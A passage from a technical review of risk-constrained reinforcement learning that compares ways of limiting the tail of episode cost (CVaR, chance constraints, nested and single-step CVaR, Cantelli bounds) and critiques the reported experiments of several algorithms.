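This charge still gives the agent a reason to keep further costs low after an episode has passed the limit. In the two-step example by Xu and Mannor, an agent that had already reached the cost limit of 2 did better under the chance constraint by gambling on a cost of 0 or 3 than by accepting a certain cost of 1. With η = 2, the certain cost adds a charge of 1 and the gamble adds 1.5 on average, so the agent no longer gambles.

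Like the crossing charge, this one requires the state to include the running cost. If costs are never negative, a single entry can cover all totals above η. A critic that receives the remaining threshold η − k_t instead of the running cost can evaluate any starting threshold, so it does not have to relearn everything when η changes.

Discounting the charges breaks the sum, as it did for the single charge. A designer can leave the charges undiscounted, with the difficulties described earlier, or define C as the discounted total and keep track of the discount. In the latter case, the remaining threshold z starts at η and changes at each step to

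z_(t+1) = (z_t − c_t)/γ.

Dividing by γ expresses the remaining threshold in the units of the next step. With costs of 2, 3 and 4, γ = 0.5 and η = 4, the remaining thresholds before the three steps are 4, 4 and 2. Only the last cost exceeds its threshold, and the excess of 2 is discounted to 0.5. The discounted total cost is 2 + 1.5 + 1 = 4.5, which also exceeds η by 0.5.

The arithmetic is now exact, but the guarantee covers only the discounted total, so late costs can again go largely unpunished.

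The threshold η also has to change as the policy changes. As training lowers the cost of the worst episodes, VaR falls, and keeping η at its old value overstates CVaR. By the formula, η should rise if more than a fraction δ of recent episodes cost more than η, and fall if fewer did.

### Bäuerle and Ott's reduction to an ordinary decision problem

Bäuerle and Ott (2011), in *Markov Decision Processes with Average-Value-at-Risk criteria*, used the formula to minimise the CVaR of an agent's discounted cost. They had no separate reward. The difficulty was that CVaR does not obey the Bellman recursion. Their solution was to exchange two minimisations:

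min over π of min over η of { η + E[(C − η)+]/δ } = min over η of { η + (1/δ) · min over π of E[(C − η)+] }.

On the right, the policy is optimized with η fixed. This inner problem is an ordinary Markov decision process whose state includes the remaining threshold z. The only cost comes at the end of the episode and equals the amount by which z has fallen below zero. Bäuerle and Ott prove that, for a fixed horizon, the best policy needs only the time, the current state and z as inputs. The outer problem is a search over a single number, the starting threshold η. They show that it has a solution because the objective is continuous in η and grows without limit as η goes to plus or minus infinity.

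In one of their examples, an agent chooses between a certain cost of 0.5 and a gamble that costs 0 or 2 with equal probability. With δ = 0.5, an agent that minimises CVaR would choose the certain cost (a CVaR of 0.5 against 2), while one that minimises VaR would choose the gamble (a VaR of 0 against 0.5).

The other example shows that CVaR doesn't count avoidable costs outside the tail. An agent can leave a game at a cost of 0.5 or continue at no immediate cost. Each time it continues, it has a 50% chance of landing in a state that costs 1 at the next step, and otherwise it returns to the start. With two steps, γ = 0.4 and δ = 0.5, compare a policy that always continues with one that continues once and then leaves. In the bad half of episodes, both have a discounted cost of 0.4. In the good half, the first policy has a cost of 0 and the second has a discounted cost of 0.2. Both have a CVaR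 of 0.4 because only the bad half counts. But if the agent has returned to the start with one step left, leaving is worse, because continuing costs nothing within the remaining step. A plan that is optimal at the outset can therefore include a bad decision later.

Bäuerle and Ott suggest that a decision maker could express risk aversion by fixing the threshold η instead of δ. The problem is then ordinary throughout, and the rest of the plan stays optimal for what remains of the threshold. When CVaR is a constraint rather than the objective, the reward also helps to choose between policies with the same tail.

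### Learning the policy, the threshold and the penalty together

Chow and colleagues used the reduction to build learning algorithms that maximise reward, or minimise a main cost, under a CVaR limit. They first showed that searching over policies and thresholds η together allows exactly the same policies as the original constraint. A policy with CVaR ≤ d satisfies the combined constraint when η equals its VaR. Conversely, a policy that satisfies the combined constraint for some η has CVaR at most d, because every η gives an upper bound on CVaR.

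After running a batch of episodes with the current policy, their basic algorithm makes three updates:

- It raises η if more than a fraction δ of the episodes cost at least η, and lowers it if fewer did.
- It changes the policy's parameters along an estimated gradient in which each episode's reward has a penalty of (λ/δ)(C − η)+.
- It raises λ if η plus the average excess divided by δ is above d, and lowers it otherwise.

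The step sizes shrink at different rates, so that η changes fastest, the policy more slowly and λ slowest. The convergence proof depends on this separation, which lets Chow and colleagues treat the policy and λ as fixed when they analyse η. They can then assume that η has already reached its best value when they analyse the policy, and that both η and the policy have converged when they analyse λ. The proof shows that the policy converges with probability one to a locally optimal one, assuming finitely many states and actions, a maximum episode length, and some policy that satisfies the constraint with a margin. A locally optimal policy can still be much worse than the best one.

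The update of η is also proportional to λ, so if λ falls to zero, η stops changing and can become outdated. This is safe because an outdated η makes the CVaR estimate too high, which eventually raises λ and restarts the updates to η.

In the basic algorithm, every action in an episode shares the same penalty. To reduce the resulting noise, Chow and colleagues developed actor-critic versions, in which the critic receives the remaining threshold as part of the state and the penalty arrives at the end of the episode. One version updates η only when an episode ends. Another updates it at every step by comparing the critic's estimates for a slightly higher and a slightly lower starting threshold. The proofs for these versions require the critic's error to vanish and sampled states to follow the discounted visiting frequencies. States sampled by simply following the policy don't meet the second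 requirement, and Chow and colleagues left that case to future work.

They tested the algorithms on a buyer who has to purchase a good within 20 steps. The price starts at 1 and either doubles or halves at each step, waiting costs 0.1 per step, and γ is 0.95. The limit on the total discounted cost was 3, with δ = 0.05. They evaluated each trained policy on 10,000 episodes:

| Algorithm | Constraint | Mean cost | VaR | CVaR |
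|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient | none | 1.177 | 4.005 | 4.464 |
| Policy gradient | CVaR | 1.997 | 2.000 | 2.000 |
| Policy gradient | chance | 1.994 | 2.000 | 2.058 |
| Actor-critic | none | 1.113 | 3.220 | 3.331 |
| Actor-critic, η updated per episode | CVaR | 1.343 | 1.290 | 2.208 |
| Actor-critic, η updated per step | CVaR | 1.326 | 1.283 | 2.145 |
| Actor-critic | chance | 1.817 | 2.300 | 4.006 |

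All the constrained agents met their own constraint. The actor-critic agent with the chance constraint learned a policy like policy B. Its VaR of 2.3 is well within the limit, but its worst 5% of episodes had an average cost of 4.006. The agents with a CVaR constraint had no such tail. Avoiding it raised the mean cost by about 20% for actor-critic and 70% for policy gradient.

The CVaR agents were also more cautious than necessary, with a CVaR between 2.0 and 2.2 when 3 was allowed. Chow and colleagues attribute this to local optimality. They point out that mixing a cautious policy with the unconstrained one would use up the slack and lower the mean cost. However, the cautious policy would have to run in most episodes. For any fixed η, the bound on CVaR is linear in the mixing probability. CVaR is the minimum of these bounds over η, so the mixture's CVaR is at least the weighted average of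 the two policies' CVaRs. With the policy gradient, the unconstrained policy could therefore run in at most about 41% of episodes.

The learned policies may not be very good. If the published set-up lets the buyer purchase immediately at the starting price of 1, the cost is 1 with no risk, which is less than the average cost of any learned policy. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how the constraints change the tail than of how well the algorithms find good policies.

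In another experiment, an agent chose which of four kinds of advertisement to show a simulated website user over 15 steps. The simulator was based on real data, and the reward was the discounted number of clicks. The tail was the users with the fewest clicks, and the constraint required an average return of at least 0.12 in the worst 5% of episodes. With the constraint, the policy gradient method's average in those episodes rose from 0.037 to 0.126, while its mean return over all episodes fell from 0.396 to 0.287. For the actor-critic method, the worst-5% average rose from 0 to 0.137 and the mean return fell from 0.581 to 0.253.

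These numbers are hard to reconcile with a reward that simply counts clicks. If the average in the worst 5% is positive, more than 95% of users clicked at least once. A click is worth at least 0.75 after discounting, even at the last step, so the mean return would have to be above 0.7. Either the simulator's reward was not a plain count or the tail average is defined differently, so the size of the trade-off is uncertain.

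### How many episodes the tail requires

The convergence proofs don't estimate how much experience an agent needs. Wang, Kallus and Sun (2023), in *Near-Minimax-Optimal Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with CVaR*, do so for agents that maximise the CVaR of their return, which is the average return of their worst episodes. They use an undiscounted version of Bäuerle and Ott's state, in which the remaining budget falls by the amount of each reward.

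Their measure is regret, the total amount by which the CVaR of the agent's policies falls short of the best possible CVaR over K episodes. With returns scaled to lie between 0 and 1, they prove that the regret of any algorithm must, on some problems, be at least of the order of

√( |S||A|K/δ ),

where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. Their own algorithm has a regret of order √(|S||A|K)/δ in general, up to logarithmic factors. It matches the lower bound if returns have a continuous distribution whose density is not too small.

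Dividing by K gives the average shortfall per episode. Reducing this average to a fixed level takes at least a number of episodes proportional to 1/δ, according to the lower bound, and at most a number proportional to 1/δ², according to the general upper bound. Going from a 5% tail to a 0.5% tail therefore multiplies the required number of episodes by between 10 and 100. *Provably Efficient CVaR RL in Low-rank MDPs* (Zhao, Zhan and colleagues, 2023) extends the approach to problems with too many states for a table, provided that the transition probabilities have a simple hidden structure. Its guarantee also requires a number of samples proportional to 1/δ².

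### Spreading the final charge over the episode

Bäuerle and Ott's charge arrives only at the end of the episode, so in a long episode the agent has to work out which of many earlier actions caused it. The charge never arrives if the task has no end. *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (Muni, Taboga and colleagues, 2026) shows that this also makes the standard training procedure fail.

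Let v(s, z) be the lowest achievable expected excess from state s with remaining threshold z. Because there is no charge along the way, the recursion for tasks without an end is

v(s, z) = γ · min over a of E[ v(s′, (z − c)/γ) ].

A table of zeros satisfies this equation exactly, so a learner that starts from zeros, as is usual, never learns anything. Starting from other bounded values doesn't help, because each update multiplies the largest possible entry by γ and the table shrinks towards zero. The correct solution is unbounded, because the excess keeps growing as z falls further below zero. Bäuerle and Ott's convergence result holds within a restricted class of functions with this shape, but it is unclear how to keep a neural network within that class.

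Muni and colleagues subtract the excess that the agent has already incurred, (−z)+, from the value. The recursion for the new value has a charge at every step,

(c − z)+ − (−z)+,

which is the discounted form of the charge e_t derived above. The subtracted amount depends only on the present z and not on later actions, so the best policy stays the same. The new value can't exceed the largest possible discounted cost, and repeated updates converge to it from any bounded starting table.

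They illustrate the difference with an episode that includes rewards as well as costs. The table below shows it with rewards as negative costs, for γ = 0.5 and a starting threshold of 0:

| Step | Cost | Remaining threshold before the step | Charge without redistribution | Charge with redistribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | −1 | −2 | 0 | −1 |
| 3 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 0 |

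The gain at step 0 produces no immediate refund but creates room under the threshold. That room absorbs 2 of the 3 units of cost at step 1, and the agent is charged for the remaining unit. At step 2 it gets a refund of 1. After discounting, the charges add up to 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25, which equals the amount by which the discounted total cost exceeds the threshold. The two match because the remaining threshold is adjusted for the discount. They did not match under the earlier charge for crossing the limit, because its refund had a smaller weight than the charge it was meant to cancel.

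The remaining threshold can take any value, so a table has to use a grid of thresholds. If rewards are never positive, always rounding the threshold in one direction gives a lower bound on the best CVaR, and always rounding it in the other gives an upper bound. With a grid spacing of Δ, each bound is within γΔ/((1 − γ)δ) of the true value, or 1,980Δ when γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.05. If each step costs at most 1, discounted totals can reach 100, and guaranteeing that each bound is within 1 of the true value requires a spacing of about 0.0005. Covering the range from −100 to 100 would then take about 400,000 grid points for each state.

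The agent can update the entries for all thresholds without extra experience, because after observing a cost and a next state it can calculate what the remaining threshold would have become from any starting value. One training run also covers every δ, because δ only affects which starting threshold is best. Muni and colleagues prove that this form of Q-learning, which learns a value for each action from observed transitions, converges to the solution on the grid if the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often and the step sizes shrink suitably.

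The experiments tested the method with a simulated robot on a grid, where each move cost 1, entering a crater cost 10, and moves sometimes went in an unintended direction. The table had 5,000 threshold levels. Training used ten random seeds, and each resulting policy ran for 10,000 episodes at values of δ from 0.01 to 1. As δ fell, the worst episodes became less costly and the robot entered fewer craters. At small δ, the robot's policy had a better CVaR than a policy trained on the average cost. The Q-learning results closely matched those of a planner that knew the transition probabilities, except at δ between 0.5 and 0.6, where the robot was switching from a short route to a longer, safer one. The upper and lower bounds got closer as the grid became finer.

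The tests compared the method with a policy trained on the average, so they do not measure how much redistribution speeds up learning. This matters little for tasks without an end, because the usual procedure learns nothing there without redistribution, but the size of the benefit is unknown for episodes that end. The tests also covered only small tabular problems with CVaR as the objective. To use the charge under a constraint, a designer would multiply it by λ/δ, subtract the result from a separate reward, and adjust λ and η as in the algorithms by Chow and colleagues.

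### When the cost is only 0 or 1

Suppose an episode costs 1 if it fails and 0 otherwise, as under the single charge for the first violation, and let p be the probability of failure. If p is below δ, the worst fraction δ of episodes contains all the failures and some successes, so

CVaR_δ(C) = p/δ.

If p is at least δ, the worst fraction δ consists entirely of failures and CVaR is 1. A CVaR limit d between 0 and 1 is equivalent to p ≤ δd, which is an ordinary limit on the failure probability, set below δ. For example, δ = 0.1 and d = 0.5 give p ≤ 0.05. At η = 0, the tail charge is λ/δ at the first violation and zero elsewhere. It differs from the indicator charge only in the scale of λ, so using CVaR here only adds a threshold to tune.

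Applying CVaR to the number of unsafe steps N changes the constraint to the limit on the expected count that follows from Boole's inequality. If fewer than a fraction δ of episodes fail, then VaR is 0 and CVaR_δ(N) = E[N]/δ, so requiring CVaR_δ(N) to be below 1 is the same as requiring E[N] to be below δ.

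## Applying CVaR at each state or step

Penalizing the tail of the distribution of total episode cost requires the state to include the cost accumulated so far. Many algorithms avoid this by applying CVaR to the future cost from each visited state or to the cost of a single step. Both approaches work with standard reinforcement learning algorithms, but neither directly limits the CVaR of total episode cost.

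### Predicting the distribution of future cost

An ordinary cost critic estimates the average future cost of an action in a given state, while a distributional critic estimates the whole distribution of that cost, or enough of it to calculate a CVaR. The learner can then penalise each action by λ times its CVaR instead of λ times the average.

The earliest versions assumed that future cost follows a Gaussian (normal) distribution. *Worst Cases Policy Gradients* (2019) made this choice because training needs a CVaR for every stored transition at every update, and a Gaussian has a simple formula for it. In 2021, Yang, Simão and colleagues brought the idea to constrained problems with an algorithm called WCSAC (worst-case soft actor-critic). Its critic predicts a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each state and action, which give

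CVaR_δ = μ + σ · φ(z)/δ.

Here φ is the standard normal density, and z is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability δ. The ratio φ(z)/δ is that variable's average value when it exceeds z, about 2.06 at δ = 0.05. *GIN* (2022), a paper on autonomous driving, describes WCSAC as requiring this CVaR to be at most d at every time step.

The formula can be wrong even if the mean and standard deviation are exact. Policy C from the warehouse example has a cost of 6 in 10% of episodes and 0 in the rest, so its mean is 0.6 and its standard deviation is 1.8. The formula gives a CVaR of 0.6 + 2.06 × 1.8 = 4.3, which is within the limit of 5. The true CVaR is 6, and the policy also breaks the chance constraint. For policy B, the formula gives 22 instead of 40. A limit on the Gaussian estimate is therefore not a safe approximation of either constraint.

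*Worst Cases Policy Gradients* acknowledges that a Gaussian has thin tails, but argues that this matters little when a collision is the worst possible outcome and has a fixed penalty. Policies B and C also have a fixed worst cost, but the formula still underestimates their tails.

Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, measured the error on trained policies in two simulated tasks. In the first, a four-legged robot had to run on a limited battery, and in the second, a robot had to reach a goal while avoiding hazards. The constraint allowed at most 2% of episodes to exceed the cost limit. For the trained policies, the limit was a median of 6.1 standard deviations above the mean cost in the first task and 5.0 in the second. Under a Gaussian, the probability of a violation would be about one in a billion and a few in ten million, respectively. The robots exceeded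 the limit in about 0.2% and 1.1% of episodes. According to the paper, the Gaussian underestimated the violation rate by a factor of about 2 million in the first task and 30,000 in the second.

These factors apply to the probability of exceeding a distant limit, and the error in CVaR is much smaller. Tangri and Calliess fitted the Gaussian to the cost of whole episodes and did not run WCSAC. Even so, the error could mislead a learner in the second task, where the robot had already used more than half of its 2% allowance. At δ = 0.02, the Gaussian formula puts CVaR only 2.4 standard deviations above the mean, so a learner that relied on it would allow the robot to take much more risk.

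### The worst futures are not the worst episodes

A second problem is that the worst futures from a state may not belong to the worst episodes, and a more accurate distribution would not fix this. Suppose δ = 0.1 and an episode has two steps. Whatever the agent does, the first step has a cost of 8 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise. At the second step, the agent chooses between a steady action whose cost is 1 and a gamble whose cost is 4 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise.

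After either first step, the steady action has a CVaR of 1 and the gamble has a CVaR of 4, so a learner that penalises CVaR at each state prefers the steady action. But the worst tenth of episodes are those that began with a cost of 8, because all others cost at most 4 whichever second action is taken. In these worst episodes, the average further cost is what matters, and it is lower for the gamble (0.4) than for the steady action (1).

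| Action at the second step | CVaR of future cost at that step | CVaR of the episode |
|---|---|---|
| Steady | 1 | 9 |
| Gamble | 4 | 8.4 |

Only the gamble meets a limit of 8.5 on the episode's CVaR. At the first step, the critic's undiscounted CVaR is correct because it covers the whole episode. But the learner adjusts each action using the estimate for the state in which the agent takes it, so the correct estimate at the first step doesn't affect the action at the second.

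Enforcing the limit at every state can also be much too strict. For example, an agent might reach a state in one episode out of 1,000 and always incur a cost of 50 from there. The CVaR at that state is 50, but if all other episodes have zero cost, the CVaR of the total episode cost at δ = 0.1 is only 0.5.

### Time inconsistency and nested CVaR

The two-step example also shows that episode-level CVaR is time-inconsistent, meaning that the best plan at the start can include later actions that are no longer best when the agent reapplies the same criterion at that point. At the start, the best plan is to gamble after a bad first step. Once the bad step has happened, the steady action has the lower CVaR of the remaining cost.

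Nested CVaR removes this inconsistency by working backwards from the end. It calculates the CVaR of the last step, treats the result as a fixed cost, and then calculates the CVaR of the step before:

ρ_t(s) = CVaR_δ( c + ρ_(t+1)(s′) ).

Ruszczyński (2010) developed this approach for Markov decision processes with a general class of risk measures. Nested CVaR has its own Bellman recursion, so a plan that is best at the start remains best later. But it can differ from the CVaR of the episode's total cost. In the example, always gambling has a nested CVaR of 8 + 4 = 12, because it takes the worst tenth of outcomes within the worst tenth. Only 1% of episodes have a cost that high, and the episode-level CVaR is 8.4. At every state, WCSAC calculates a single CVaR for all future cost, which differs from both measures.

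Nested CVaR can also be lower than the episode-level CVaR. Suppose an agent has a 6% chance of failing at the first step and, if it survives, a 6% chance of failing at the second. A failure costs 1 and ends the episode. The agent fails in 11.6% of episodes, so at δ = 0.1 the episode-level CVaR is 1. After a safe first step, the CVaR of the second is 0.06/0.1 = 0.6. The worst tenth of first steps consists of the 6% that fail, with a value of 1, and another 4% with a value of 0.6. The nested CVaR is (0.06 × 1 + 0.04 × 0.6)/0.1 = 0.84. With a limit of 0.9, this policy satisfies the nested constraint even though 11.6% of its episodes exceed the limit. The nested constraint is therefore not a safe approximation of the chance constraint or of the episode-level CVaR constraint.

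### Changing the tail fraction along the way

For a fixed policy, one can calculate the episode's CVaR from later states if the tail fraction changes from state to state. In the two-step example, all of the episodes with a bad first step belong to the tail, so the right fraction there is 100%, and CVaR becomes an ordinary average. After a good first step, the right fraction is zero. In general,

CVaR_δ(C) = max over ξ of E[ ξ(s′) · CVaR_δξ(s′)(C | s′) ],

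where the weights ξ(s′) lie between 0 and 1/δ and average 1. In the example, ξ is 10 after a bad first step and 0 after a good one.

Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015) used this formula to search for the best policy. They added the current tail fraction to the state and chose the best action for each combination of state and fraction. Hau and colleagues (2023) gave a counterexample in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* showing that the resulting policy can be suboptimal. In their example, the agent maximises the CVaR of its return, and the method selects an action with a predicted CVaR of 100 but a true CVaR of 0.

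The formula is correct for a fixed policy, but a planner can't necessarily use it to choose each action separately. Which episodes are worst depends on the whole policy, so changing an action at one state can change the correct tail fraction at another. *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (2025) traces the failure to a gap between the value the method calculates for a policy and the policy's actual CVaR. Bäuerle and Ott's method avoids this problem by fixing the threshold η before optimising the policy.

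### Replacing the Gaussian with quantiles

Later algorithms dropped the Gaussian assumption. Their critics predict several quantiles of future cost, such as the levels that the cost stays below with probability 0.90, 0.91 and so on. The algorithms then average the highest predictions to estimate CVaR for a distribution of any shape.

CVaR-CPO, which Zhang, Leng and colleagues published in 2025, uses a critic whose predicted quantiles cannot cross, so the predicted 90% level is never above the predicted 95% level. It also adds a cost budget to the state, according to *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2026). This budget starts at an estimate of the episode's VaR and plays the role of Bäuerle and Ott's remaining threshold, which WCSAC lacks. CVaR-CPO's main drawback is that it needs more experience,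 because it learns only from episodes of the current policy.

*Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (Keswani, Jain and Bhattacharyya, 2026) uses a quantile critic without a budget. ("Langevin" refers to random noise added while training the reward critics, which is meant to avoid poor solutions.) The learner penalises the predicted CVaR at each state, as in WCSAC, but adjusts λ using the costs of recent whole episodes. It raises λ if the CVaR of these costs is above d and lowers it otherwise. Keswani and colleagues chose this rule because WCSAC adjusts λ using the critic's estimate, so the penalty stays too small if the critic underestimates the tail early in training.

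The multiplier therefore responds to the correct quantity, the episode-level CVaR, but the penalty still acts on the tail at each state. In the two-step example, suppose both actions earn the same reward and the limit is 8.5. The learner chooses the steady action, whose episode-level CVaR of 9 exceeds the limit, so λ rises. A larger λ only strengthens the preference for the steady action, so the learner never switches to the gamble, which would satisfy the limit.

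Keswani and colleagues prove that the error in the critic's CVaR is at most 1/√δ times the root-mean-square error of its predicted quantiles. At δ = 0.05, this factor is about 4.5. An engineer could lower the limit by the possible error, but Keswani and colleagues did not, because the true error is unknown and the critic's training loss was small.

They tested the method on ten Safety Gymnasium tasks with a limit of 25. Its average cost was below the limit on all ten, and it had the lowest cost of the six algorithms on seven, including one tie. However, the tail fraction was 0.5, so even fully satisfying the CVaR constraint would only guarantee that at most half of all episodes exceed the limit. The reported costs are also averages, which do not show how bad the worst episodes were. In a driving simulator with a much stricter limit of 0.1, every method's average cost stayed above the limit.

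Tetteh and Fleming did measure the tail of whole episodes. They trained WCSAC with a Gaussian critic on four simulated movement tasks, using δ = 0.1, a fixed penalty weight of λ = 5 and a limit of 25. After training, they ran each policy for 100 episodes and calculated the CVaR of the episode costs. All three training runs met the limit on two of the tasks, but not on the other two. A penalty at each state can control the episode's tail in practice, but nothing guarantees that it will. Because λ was fixed, the failures might have occurred because the penalty was too small.

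### A navigation system with a budget in the state

VIA, by He and colleagues, adapts CVaR-CPO to learn from stored experience. Like CVaR-CPO, it has a quantile critic and a cost budget in the state. To penalise an action, it averages the predicted quantiles that are at or above the remaining budget. This average does not depend on how likely the agent is to go over budget. With a remaining budget of 4, an action with a 1% chance of costing 10 gets the same penalty as one with a 50% chance. The expected excess, which the episode-level formula uses, is 0.06 for the first action and 3 for the second.

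VIA also adjusts λ differently. It raises λ if the estimated VaR plus the mean episode cost is above d. He and colleagues use the mean because a critic trained on old experience may be unreliable, and they argue that VaR already contains information about the tail. But VaR ignores how much the worst episodes cost. The table applies the rule to the four warehouse policies, with δ = 0.05 and a limit of 5:

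| Policy | VaR + mean cost | True CVaR | Effect on λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 4 | rises |
| B | 2 | 40 | falls |
| C | 6.6 | 6 | rises |
| D | 6.75 | 4.5 | rises |

The rule would accept only policy B, which has by far the worst tail, and keep raising the penalty on A and D, which satisfy the CVaR constraint.

In simulation, a wheeled robot had to reach a goal among eight obstacles. Each step within 0.5 m of an obstacle incurred a cost of 1, and a collision ended the episode. With δ = 0.1 and a limit of 10, VIA reached the goal in 98.3% of episodes and collided in 1.7%. The best of the methods that constrain average cost reached the goal in 90.0% and collided in 4.0%. WCSAC collided in 12.0% and CVaR-CPO in 24.0%. He and colleagues rebuilt both on the same base algorithm as VIA, so these figures may not reflect the original versions.

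The results give little evidence of whether the CVaR constraint held. He and colleagues report average costs, which were between 1.2 and 3.5 for the constrained methods, but not the cost of the worst episodes. Collisions are also a poor measure of this, because a robot stops adding costs once it crashes. If it spends three steps too close to an obstacle before crashing, the episode's cost is about 3, well within the limit of 10, so a policy that crashed this way in every episode would satisfy the constraint.

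After training, He and colleagues checked whether small errors in the robot's observations could make it choose a dangerous action. They calculated guaranteed bounds on the actions the policy could choose, then simulated nine actions within these bounds at each state. They did not check the other actions within the bounds for collisions. For VIA, all nine simulated actions avoided collisions at 99.1% of the states, compared with 97.4% for the method with the lowest average cost. In 500 trials with a physical robot, VIA reached the goal in 90.0% and collided in 8.0%.

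### CVaR over single steps

Another approach applies CVaR to the cost of individual steps. Imagine putting the steps from many episodes into one pool, with later steps discounted as usual. Single-step CVaR is the average cost of the most expensive fraction δ of this pool. Lee, Pougkakiotis and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents*, developed constraints of this kind. With a limit d₁ on the cost of a step, the constraint is

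min over η of { η + E[(c − η)+]/δ } ≤ d₁,

where the expectation is over the pool. This is the formula for the episode's CVaR with a step's cost c in place of the total C. For a fixed η and λ, the agent receives the reward

r − λ( η + (c − η)+/δ ).

The penalty depends only on the current state and action, so the state does not need to include the cost accumulated so far. For example, suppose the cost is a robot's speed, η is 2 metres per second and δ is 0.05. The penalty is λη + 0.5λ/0.05 = λη + 10λ for a step at 2.5 metres per second, and λη for a step at 1.9.

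The main theoretical advantage is that penalised training can be exact. For a fixed η, the problem is an ordinary CMDP. If some policy satisfies the constraint with a margin, the best penalised value at the right λ equals the best constrained return. Lee and colleagues extend this result to the choice of η, provided the margin exists for every η in some interval containing the best one. For instance, if some policy never incurs a cost, the margin exists for 0 ≤ η < d₁. Restricting the policies to a large neural network adds only a small error. Lee and colleagues point out that earlier work on the CVaR of whole episodes, including Chow and colleagues', had not established such a link between the penalised and original problems. It is still unknown whether the result holds without the condition on η.

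Lee and colleagues' algorithm trains a policy with a standard method for the current η and λ, updates both using sampled episodes, and repeats. They prove that this approaches a solution that small changes to η cannot improve, though it may not be the best overall. The proof assumes that each round of training comes close to the best policy for the current settings, which takes a lot of training. The experiments took between 5 and 18 million steps.

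In one set of experiments, simulated robots had to limit their speed despite random noise in their actions. The threshold η settled at the level that a fraction δ of the measured speeds exceeded, which is where the formula puts it. Other experiments used four navigation tasks in which each unsafe step cost 1:

| Task | Cost without constraint | Cost with constraint | Reward without constraint | Reward with constraint |
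|---|---|---|---|---|
| Button | 150.8 | 0 | 24.3 | 2.6 |
| Circle | 206.7 | 0 | 60.2 | 39.2 |
| Goal | 45.1 | 0 | 21.9 | 13.6 |
| Push | 38.5 | 0 | 0.9 | 2.4 |

Each figure is an average over only ten episodes. Even if all ten are safe, the true failure rate could be as high as 26% at 95% confidence. In the Button task, the agent also lost almost 90% of its reward.

When the cost is 1 for an unsafe step and 0 for a safe one, single-step CVaR adds little to a limit on the expected number of unsafe steps. As with whole episodes, CVaR equals p/δ when the share p of unsafe steps is below δ, so limiting it is equivalent to limiting that expected number.

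### How bad steps group into episodes

Single-step CVaR cannot detect whether bad steps are spread across many episodes or concentrated in a few. Suppose episodes have 1,000 steps, costs are undiscounted, and 1% of all steps cost 1. One policy has ten bad steps in every episode. Another has 1% of episodes in which every step is bad and none in the rest. With δ = 0.05, the two compare as follows:

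| | Ten bad steps in every episode | 1% of episodes bad throughout |
|---|---|---|
| Single-step CVaR | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Expected total cost | 10 | 10 |
| P(C > 5) | 1 | 0.01 |
| Episode-level CVaR | 10 | 200 |

With a limit of d = 5, the first policy breaks the chance constraint in every episode, while the second satisfies it. With a limit of 25, both satisfy the chance constraint, but the second has a CVaR eight times the limit. No limit on single-step CVaR can accept one of these policies and reject the other because, like expected cost, it depends only on how often the agent takes each action in each state.

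Limiting the costliest steps addresses the danger directly when a single step can do the harm by itself, as when excessive force breaks a robot's gripper. It is less suitable when the harm builds up gradually, as when a battery drains over a whole episode, because no single step needs to be unusual.

A strict enough limit on single steps can still guarantee the chance constraint. By Markov's inequality, P(C > 5) ≤ 0.05 holds if the expected total cost is at most 0.25. In an episode of 1,000 steps that each cost 0 or 1, at most 0.025% of steps can cost 1 on average, which corresponds to a single-step CVaR of 0.005. Both policies in the table have 40 times this CVaR, so this limit would reject even the second one, which satisfies the chance constraint.

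## Bounding the tail with the mean and variance of the cost

Markov's inequality bounds the probability of a violation using only the mean cost, so the resulting limit is very strict. Adding the variance gives a much tighter bound when costs vary little between episodes. It also eases the practical problem that few episodes reach the tail being constrained.

### How little data the tail provides

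Suppose a policy exceeds the cost limit with probability p, and an engineer estimates p from the share of violations in N independent episodes. The variance of this estimate is p(1 − p)/N. Dividing it by p² gives the relative variance, which compares the noise with the quantity itself:

(1 − p)/(pN), or about 1/(pN) when p is small.

If p = 0.001, an average of one episode in a batch of 1,000 exceeds the limit. The relative variance of the estimate of p is about 1, so its typical error is about as large as p. About 37% of batches contain no violation, another 37% contain exactly one, and the rest contain two or more.

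To adjust λ, a learning algorithm must estimate the difference between p and δ, which is often harder than estimating p. Tangri and Calliess show that if p = cδ, the relative variance of this difference is (c/(1 − c))² times the expression above. When δ = 0.001, estimating the difference with a target error of 10% of its value takes about 200,000 episodes if p is half of δ, and about 9 million if p is 90% of δ.

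CVaR has a similar problem, because its estimate depends on how far costs exceed VaR, and only a fraction δ of episodes exceed it. The relative variance is therefore of order 1/(δN). With δ = 0.001 and 1,000 episodes, a single episode determines the estimated excess. Costs with a fixed maximum can be an exception. If costs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, for example, the worst 0.1% of episodes all cost between 0.999 and 1, so even a small sample gives a good estimate of CVaR. The policy gradient doesn't benefit from this, because without a critic its relative variance is at least (1 − δ)/(δN) for every policy.

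A test without any violations also leaves some uncertainty. If the true violation probability is p, the chance that N independent episodes are all safe is (1 − p)^N, or about e^(−pN). This falls below 5% once pN exceeds 3, so zero violations in N episodes give an upper bound on p of about 3/N at 95% confidence. After 1,000 episodes the bound is 0.003, three times the limit in the example. Lowering it to 0.001 takes about 3,000 episodes. The policy must also stay fixed throughout the test, so an engineer can't pool episodes from different stages of training.

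### Cantelli's inequality

Let μ be the mean of an episode's total cost C and σ² its variance. For any x above 0, Cantelli's inequality states that

P(C − μ ≥ x) ≤ σ² / (σ² + x²).

The bound above follows from Markov's inequality. For any u ≥ 0, if C − μ is at least x, then (C − μ + u)² is at least (x + u)². The expected value of (C − μ + u)² is σ² + u², so the probability that C − μ is at least x is at most (σ² + u²)/(x + u)². Choosing u = σ²/x minimizes this ratio and gives the bound.

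To bound the probability of a violation, Tangri and Calliess set x to d − μ, the distance from the mean cost to the limit. Requiring the bound to be at most δ and rearranging gives

(1/δ − 1)σ² ≤ (d − μ)², with μ ≤ d.

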